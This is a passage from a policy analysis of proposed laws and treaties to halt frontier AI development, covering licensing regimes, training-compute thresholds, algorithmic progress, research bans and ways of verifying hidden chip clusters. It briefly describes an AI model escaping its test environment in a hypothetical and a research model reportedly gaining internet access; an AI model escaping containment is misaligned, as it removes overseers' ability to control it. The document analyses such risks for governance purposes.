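An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order any model or application to be shut down. If a developer broke one of the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. *A Narrow Path* goes further and would let regulators stop training runs or whole projects, have teams fired and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

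In ControlAI's American version, commissioners with staggered terms would run the regulator. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Company fees would fund the agency, much as they help fund the US drug regulator, and ControlAI thinks this would encourage prompt decisions. But an agency funded by fees has a stake in keeping companies in business, which is a problem if its main task is to refuse them licences. A regulator independent of the government would also be much harder to create in China.

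The British draft has no licences and puts the home secretary in charge, though another public body could enforce it. It relies mostly on criminal law. Individuals who developed superintelligence or automated AI research could face life in prison, and companies could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would order the weights, code and hardware destroyed, except for anything it needed as evidence.

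Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without the company watching, so that the company couldn't train for the test. The home secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no law. A precursor skill approaching a level that threatened national security would be sufficient grounds. This is a great deal of power to base on a forecast, although the home secretary would have to consider milder measures first and explain any renewal to Parliament.

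### One developer's application

Suppose a company wants to use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general model that is especially good at writing software. It rents capacity from a data centre that has its own compute licence, verifies the company's identity and tracks the hardware. The company applies for a training licence with a risk plan and a shutdown procedure. It must also make a safety case that the model won't help people build biological weapons or break into computers. A regulator that applied the rules strictly would probably reject the application at this point, because a model that is good at writing software is likely to be good at finding flaws in it.

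Suppose the regulator accepts a weaker case, based on filtered training data and regular tests. The company's engineers then write the training code with only trivial help from AI. Halfway through training, the model escapes its test environment. The company has to stop, and can continue only if it removes or contains the model's ability to escape.

If the company succeeds and releases the model, a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' notes gets automatic approval, but a security firm that retrains it to attack networks does not. If an inspector later discovers that an older model designed much of the training method, the company could lose its licence and the new model, and its managers could face charges.

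The brief sets no deadlines for the regulator's decisions, so all this could take weeks or years. A company that expected a long wait would have good reason to move abroad, at least until other countries passed similar laws.

### What a developer can stop today

A shutdown order is useful only if somebody can carry it out, and OpenAI's recent experience is encouraging. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

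A leading company can stop its most important work for 11 days and start again, so a regulator's order to halt looks practical, at least inside a developer's own data centres. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. The system also can't stop copies of a model running on other people's machines. And OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, while the safety phase would give those decisions to a regulator.

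In Britain, Sobel has proposed a more modest way to transfer part of that decision. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal, a change to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties support it. The power would apply only as a last resort, for instance during large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. Because it deals with emergencies, it doesn't need a test for superintelligence, but it wouldn't prevent a company from building a dangerous model.

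### How near any country is to such laws

ControlAI has lobbied hardest in Britain. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff won this support in sixteen months, through more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they briefed who weren't already supporters signed up. The analysis ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, but it was written by members of a group that ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft.

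The supporters signed a statement that calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a ban. The roughly 70 lawmakers who wrote to Burnham in September are a better measure of support for a ban. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

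The campaign has had some results in Parliament. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate in January on an international moratorium. In September Sobel introduced the bill that ControlAI had written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. The government has refused to back this one, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

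Even if it passed, the draft would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. Its larger effect might come from requiring the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could eventually resemble ControlAI's licences, but they fall far short of a prohibition.

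The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to the full safety phase than any proposal before the Chinese or British government. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". But the regulator would be a Cabinet department, which would put it much closer to the president than the independent commission that ControlAI wants.

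Out-Law thought the bill was unlikely to get far because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured AI development. But Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

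Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the new Congress. It would avoid the problem of defining superintelligence but make the most disputed of the four prohibitions the first to become law. Its reach and its chances of passing would depend on how Congress defined self-improvement. A ban on research that AI carries out with no human involvement would be the easiest to pass, but would leave most of what Anthropic does today unaffected. If Congress instead banned AI from playing any major part in AI research, it would interrupt the daily work of the leading companies, which would presumably fight the ban hard.

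## Limits on training compute and the effect of better algorithms

A halt needs a limit that a developer can check before training begins. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, Scher and colleagues, ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute all propose limiting the compute used in training. But as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models within the same limit. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which makes its halt much more intrusive than a cap on compute alone.

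### Why the plans limit compute

Compute is convenient to regulate. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that developers can't train a model without it and can estimate the amount beforehand, and that regulators can verify it afterwards. Leading models cost millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Cheating is also hard because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model.

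The hardware also comes from very few companies. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre notes that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while AI chips are scarce and very hard to make. Only ASML builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips.

Counting the operations is not straightforward because chips can do more of them per second when they work with less precise numbers. MIRI's draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

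The plans also differ in which operations they count toward a model's training compute. MIRI counts only those in the process that adjusts the model's weights. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also counts the compute used to prepare the data and, if the model learned from a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model. If a developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the answers of a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, MIRI would count 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre slightly more than 10²⁶. Aguirre's method closes an obvious loophole, but an inspector would have to trace every model that contributed to the training data, directly or indirectly.

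Outsiders can also misjudge how much compute went into a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models have typically been too high. He can see the company's records, but a rival government that had to rely on outside estimates would know much less.

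### Where each plan sets its limit

The training compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The table compares them with existing laws and real training runs. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training compute | What the rules require above it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI: approval and monitoring | About a week on 16 H100s |
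| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI: no further training of models that predate the agreement | About ten weeks on 16 H100s |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI: no new training | Two years on 16 H100s; DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | ControlAI: a licence. Aguirre: registration. EU: duties for models with "systemic risk" | GPT-4 was the first model above it |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California: duties for "frontier models" | Most Claude models of 2026 took less |
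| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre: no training | Above any model that existed when Aguirre proposed it |

MIRI's draft sets a separate limit for older models because developers have already released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can stop large modifications. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft also lets its technical body approve exceptions, such as for self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ban's compute threshold.

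The higher thresholds could miss models that advance the frontier. According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that this figure includes training after the initial stage. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, so it would have allowed all of these models.

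The strongest models may have taken more compute. A commenter in the same thread guesses that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its Fable model and will need around 1.5 × 10²⁷ for its next large run. If so, Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of the company's models so far but would block the next one.

A cap of 10²⁷ is therefore too high to halt development. Models trained with far less compute already do a good deal of AI research, the ability MIRI most wants to keep AI systems from having. Aguirre proposed the cap for a narrower purpose, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, with legal liability and licences to deal with weaker systems. He also treats the number as only a starting point. MIRI's limit would have forbidden training any new model with more than a hundredth of the compute in Kaplan's figure.

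Such a strict threshold makes political support harder to win. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds warned that officials might dismiss a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since current laws don't count models of that size as frontier models. The commenter also suspected that legislators chose their higher thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety.

MIRI doesn't claim to know the right limit either. It calls 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that nobody could train superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms available when the agreement starts. Another commenter thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter recommends a plan that doesn't depend on one.

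Researchers have formulas that relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But a given loss doesn't translate directly into an ability such as hacking, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss itself as a limit. Companies would agree on common levels, and none would pass the next level until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The advantage over a compute cap is that the limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm lowers the loss just as extra compute does. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but sees drawbacks that a complete system would have to address. One is that loss measures only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of their skill at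 coding and science. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still build a much more capable model.

### How fast a limit loses its force

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a training compute threshold *T* must fall to *T*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to keep out models with that ability. A fixed limit becomes ten times too loose after log 10 / log *g* years.

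Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues later estimated the factor at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

| Yearly factor *g* | Time until the limit is ten times too loose | Cut needed after 5 years | Cut needed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 243-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 7,776-fold | 3.7 million billion-fold |

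Better algorithms could make a threshold that looked cautious during negotiations quite permissive by the time the treaty took effect. MIRI assumed that its agreement would take one or two years to come into force. After two years at the slower rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ did at the start. At the faster rate, it would achieve what 3.6 × 10²⁵ did, which is well above the point where ControlAI would require a licence.

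The same arithmetic applies to the limit on unmonitored chips. MIRI would let people keep computing capacity equivalent to up to 16 H100s without monitoring. As algorithms improved, that allowance would have to shrink to offer the same protection, reaching a single chip in about two and a half years if *g* is three, or about a year and a half if it is six. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

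If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then over the 20 years of *A Narrow Path*, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than a third of a second. Aguirre's cap would have to fall to what the same chip can perform in about five minutes. No chip control could enforce limits that low. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may require lower caps or eventually make compute largely irrelevant as a measure.

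### Why nobody should trust the 20-year figure

The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve at the present rate for two decades. Progress could be much slower, partly because many improvements work well only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique saves about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Developers restricted to small runs would gain much less from such techniques than the trend suggests. Other improvements help at any size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a way of stabilising the numbers inside a network, which already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016.

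Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. In this model, if a halt cut experimental compute to a hundredth and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to about an eighth of its former speed. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, a training compute threshold would then have to fall by a factor of about 16 over 20 years to keep pace, instead of a factor in the billions.

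The formula is a rough simplification, and nobody has tested it under anything like a halt. It also implies that the benefit could disappear if AI models supplied a hundred times as much research labour, which would more than cancel the loss of compute. Running so many models would take a lot of chips, but a halt on training alone leaves people free to use the chips they have.

AI is already speeding up this research. Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already passed that threshold. If algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, the yearly gain from better algorithms would rise from a factor of three to a factor of nine, and a limit would be ten times too loose after about a year.

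Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. That would help a halt succeed, since governments can restrict compute more easily than ideas.

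A sudden breakthrough worries MIRI more than the steady trend. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years' progress at once. Governments could prepare for a steady threefold improvement each year but might get no warning of another breakthrough like the transformer. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

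So the billions in the table are not a forecast. But a 20-year halt would be manageable only if algorithmic progress slowed greatly. If algorithms improved by more than about 12% a year, the compute limit would have to be cut more than tenfold over that period.

### What research MIRI would ban

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it here. If a treaty limited compute but not algorithm research, AI would continue to advance through better algorithms.

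The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This includes research on ways to spread training across many sites outside monitored facilities. It also includes work on better AI chips and better ways to make them, since a data centre with more efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. An international division would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. Teaching banned topics, and funding or publishing work on them, would also be illegal.

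Research on specific applications would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The draft mentions medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks. Researchers unsure about a project could ask the division for a ruling.

The researchers would need to ask often, because a better method for training a model to read scans might also train a better chatbot. They might not know this until they tried it, so each country would set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The division could also extend the restrictions to different approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

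### How governments would check

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the limits to them and punished violations. The United States and China would interview people who had done restricted work and place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted work. The division could also track where these researchers worked.

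MIRI thinks this is feasible because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so the plan depends on most of them being unable to make an important discovery.

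Inspectors could also check training methods. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This check applies only to runs that developers declare. Scher and colleagues admit that a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might go undetected.

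These headcounts also include only people. MIRI warned that a research ban would be harder to verify once AI that can do AI research became widespread. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, so that problem is much closer than it was in 2025. A few people with good models and enough chips might do what once took a large team, and intelligence agencies would be less likely to notice them. Governments would then have to check how people used existing models, and Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be.

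### Nuclear and chemical precedents

The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons and materials secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Courts have not settled whether this "born secret" rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

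Governments have also used incentives. From 1994 an international centre found peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists to give them less reason to sell their expertise. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a halt might need something similar, though matching what AI companies pay them would be expensive.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for controlling chips than for controlling research, because it regulates physical things. Its members have declared 97 production facilities for inspection and must restrict trade in listed ingredients. A training algorithm may be a few lines of code, which is harder to inspect or restrict.

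Nuclear secrecy was also easier to establish, because governments ran most of the early work themselves. AI companies and universities have been publishing their methods for years, and a treaty can't make those methods secret again. It could still stop funding, publication and open recruitment for new work. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, and a field whose members can't publish or hire openly would probably move much more slowly. Compute limits would then last longer, even if some research continued.

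At least one government is considering limits on part of this research. In November 2026, California published recommendations for the power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would cover far less than MIRI's ban, since people could still improve algorithms themselves.

### Freedom, surveillance and lost benefits

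A ban on teaching and publishing is a serious restriction on scientific freedom. MIRI replies that the alternative would be worse, because if algorithms kept improving, governments would have to monitor consumer computers to maintain the halt, which would affect almost everyone. Restricting a few thousand specialists is the smaller intrusion, but this argument will persuade only people who already think the halt is necessary.

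Critics also worry that a government could use the treaty's powers to track researchers and control computing for its own ends. Scher and colleagues concede the danger and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared between countries. They think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is many decades away, the surveillance would begin now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come.

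The exemption for specialised research would preserve some benefits that would otherwise be lost. But it would preserve fewer of them than it would have a few years ago, because many scientific advances that once required a specialised tool now come from general models. MIRI accepts the remaining loss as necessary to avoid extinction.

### Getting more from a finished model

A limit on training doesn't stop people from getting better results out of a model that already exists. OpenAI's o-series showed that a model can solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each answer. Users may also find better ways to prompt an old model, or connect many copies of it.

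Aguirre's plan would bar any AI system, including one made of several connected models, from running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the full capacity of 100,000 H100s. This limit would restrict only the very largest systems, and a developer could still get more from a slower system by running it for longer.

MIRI's draft has no comparable cap, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a shift towards inference could undermine the plan if governments delayed. The draft would ban research on better inference algorithms, but its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting, which anyone can experiment with.

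MIRI's technical body would test whether new prompting methods had made old models more dangerous. If they had, lowering the training threshold wouldn't help because those models would already exist, so governments would have to control inference instead.

### Changing the thresholds

All three plans allow their limits to be revised. ControlAI would leave revisions to the AI Safety Board. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety, ideally with a mathematical proof.

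The technical body in MIRI's plan would test models from monitored training runs to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produced. If waiting posed a security risk, its director could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of banned research. To last longer than 30 days, these changes would need approval from the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could block them.

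If algorithms improve at the ordinary rate, by a factor of three a year, a limit would weaken by only about 9% in thirty days. The veto is more worrying because, after a breakthrough as large as the transformer, one country's refusal would bring back a threshold that everyone knew was seven times too high. The review conferences, held every three years, would be too infrequent to deal with this, since even at the ordinary rate a limit would be 27 times too loose by the next one.

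Continually lowering the thresholds would also affect more people. MIRI chose 10²² FLOP as the monitoring threshold so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the threshold for the outright ban would have to fall to that level in a little over four years.

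## Verifying that no one is training forbidden systems

The United States and China could accept MIRI's limits on training only if each could check that the other was obeying them. A country might hide a large cluster of AI chips, or it might carry out forbidden training on chips it had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, treats these as separate problems.

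Declared chips are easier to deal with than chips nobody has found, because switching them off is always an option, if a crude one. MIRI's draft would make a data centre's operator do this if inspectors can't tell what the data centre is doing.

Under the draft, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility, and check what the chips there are doing. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, so inspectors can count different kinds of chip in the same unit. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, are linked by fast connections, or work together on a job, so an owner who spread them over several linked buildings would still have to declare them.

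The cut-off is meant to reduce the work of checking hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends first excluding as many devices as possible that are too weak for a large training run, such as personal computers, and checking only the rest.

### A timetable based on training speed

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which could finish a forbidden run soonest and are the easiest to find. The table compares the deadlines they propose with the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban training. The last column comes mostly from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory of which controls would fail first as clusters got smaller.

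| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring all clusters above this size | Power use and appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 10 MW; large chiller plants or cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 1 MW; chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 0.1 MW; fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | About as much power as 16 homes |

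The times assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed, which MIRI calls realistic but optimistic. Each deadline falls at about when the smallest cluster it covers could finish a run started on the day the agreement took effect. Larger clusters in the same group could finish sooner. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, for example, would need just over two days, but governments would have until day 10 to start monitoring it.

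A gap of a week probably matters little, since dozens of existing models have already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster hidden for months would be far more serious, because at the same speed 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in about four months.

Meeting the day-1 deadline would require a lot of preparation. MIRI expects governments to monitor their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, train inspectors, and prepare buildings for chips that have to move, all before the agreement begins. The draft gives inconsistent deadlines for the smallest clusters. Its fifth article gives countries 120 days to declare and consolidate everything above the cut-off, while an appendix allows two years. The longer period looks more realistic, although Scher and colleagues concede that a staged process gives states more opportunities to hide chips.

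### Finding the chips that already exist

Owners would first have to report their clusters, and governments would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a traceable supplier at some point.

These records would account for most of the world's chips but not all. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from Epoch AI, put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling explains part of the gap. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers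 had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A million chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Most of the missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but sales records alone can't rule out a serious secret project. They also don't show where a chip is now. Epoch AI had found the buildings for only 15% of the stock, although it was using public sources to look for large sites, and a government could demand the addresses.

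**Satellites** are good at finding large data centres but not small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those on hotels and supermarkets, and 100 H100s need only ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a country can close its airspace to them.

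**Electricity records** reveal sites that steadily draw a lot of power. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do this too, so inspectors can use the records to decide where to look but not to determine what is inside. MIRI proposes sending people to every site with an unusually high load, including all aluminium smelters, to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. This is practical for large sites, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Smaller sites would be harder to check, because the same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

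Inspectors can tell whether a building is a data center once they are inside, because server racks and their cooling are obvious. The difficulty is knowing which buildings to inspect.

Governments could also buy chips from private owners, offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities, watch the repair trade and run sting operations against smugglers. Few companies would risk prosecution to hide a cluster that they could keep using legally under monitoring. A government could hide its own cluster more easily, because it controls the police, the sales records and the electricity company.

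Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification would fail first at finding hidden chips. If nobody is trying to hide them, most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected. If somebody is, a search can't rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000, although those near the upper end would be hard to conceal. The 10,000 figure is based on a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

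MIRI broadly agrees about the limits of detection. It thinks sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Its deadlines for the smaller clusters therefore rely heavily on owners reporting them honestly.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, hardware suppliers and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Inspectors would interview such people and compare their accounts for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues examine six methods of verification. They consider the three that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work) the closest to ready, because these need little new technology. They can't say how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and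 how well they lie.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would have to protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Non-disclosure agreements could not be enforced against them. The agreement's technical body would run confidential reporting channels, and informants could stay anonymous. The asylum provisions have precedents in US law. A 1949 law let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The nuclear inspection system has no such protection for informants. Scher and colleagues leave open whether to pay whistleblowers as well, since this might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

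One argument for relying on whistleblowers is that states would sign the agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, so some of the people on any secret project would probably share that fear. This is plausible for a project with thousands of staff, but less convincing for a small one whose government had picked each person for loyalty. An offer of asylum would also do little for someone who can't leave the country.

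### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track. In his 2025 talk, Scher said about three factories probably make all the main processors for AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory the chips also need. Inspectors would follow each chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until it was installed in a declared data centre. AI chips have large memory and specialised circuits, so inspectors could tell them from phone chips, and the rest of the industry could carry on much as before.

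A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement to race to build superintelligence before anyone could respond.

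Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects under a three-way agreement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's growing chip industry would need the same monitoring as Taiwan's.

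Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to be enough today, and they doubt that anyone could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips. But the longer governments wait to begin, the more untracked chips they will have to find.

### Moving clusters into monitored facilities

Most large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners, but they would need cameras, seals and other protection against tampering, and inspectors would have continuous access. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would send the technical body an updated register of chips and locations at least every 90 days. MIRI also suggests that inspectors be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

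A smaller number of sites is easier to watch, and easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues count being able to disable them easily as an advantage because it should discourage violations.

Military and intelligence data centres are the most awkward case. No government wants foreign inspectors inside them, so the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. Rivals would also worry most about these sites, so the automated methods would have to be very good.

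### Checking what declared chips are doing

The draft permits people to keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training a new one. One way is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while separate groups of chips that answer users' questions need to exchange little data. Slow connections between the groups would therefore allow people to run models but make large-scale training very inefficient. Scher cautioned that better methods of distributed training could weaken this check, which is one reason MIRI would ban research on them.

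Inspectors could also have operators declare every job, and could then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a sample of *k* records has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of including at least one of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, so this would be practical even at an enormous data centre. But a sample of declared jobs can't reveal a job that the operator never declared, so inspectors also need some independent measurement of what the chips did.

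#### Sensors on the power supply

Recent experiments with power sensors are encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Using five seconds of recording, their software could distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

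They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a further rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a considerable setback even for a cheat who escaped detection.

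Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work and had software flag anything else, rather than teaching it what cheating looks like. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is a good result for one chip, but if a data centre had 100,000 chips and each had a sensor that performed the same way, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could respond only when many sensors went off together, as should happen during a large training run, but nobody has yet tested this at scale. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it.

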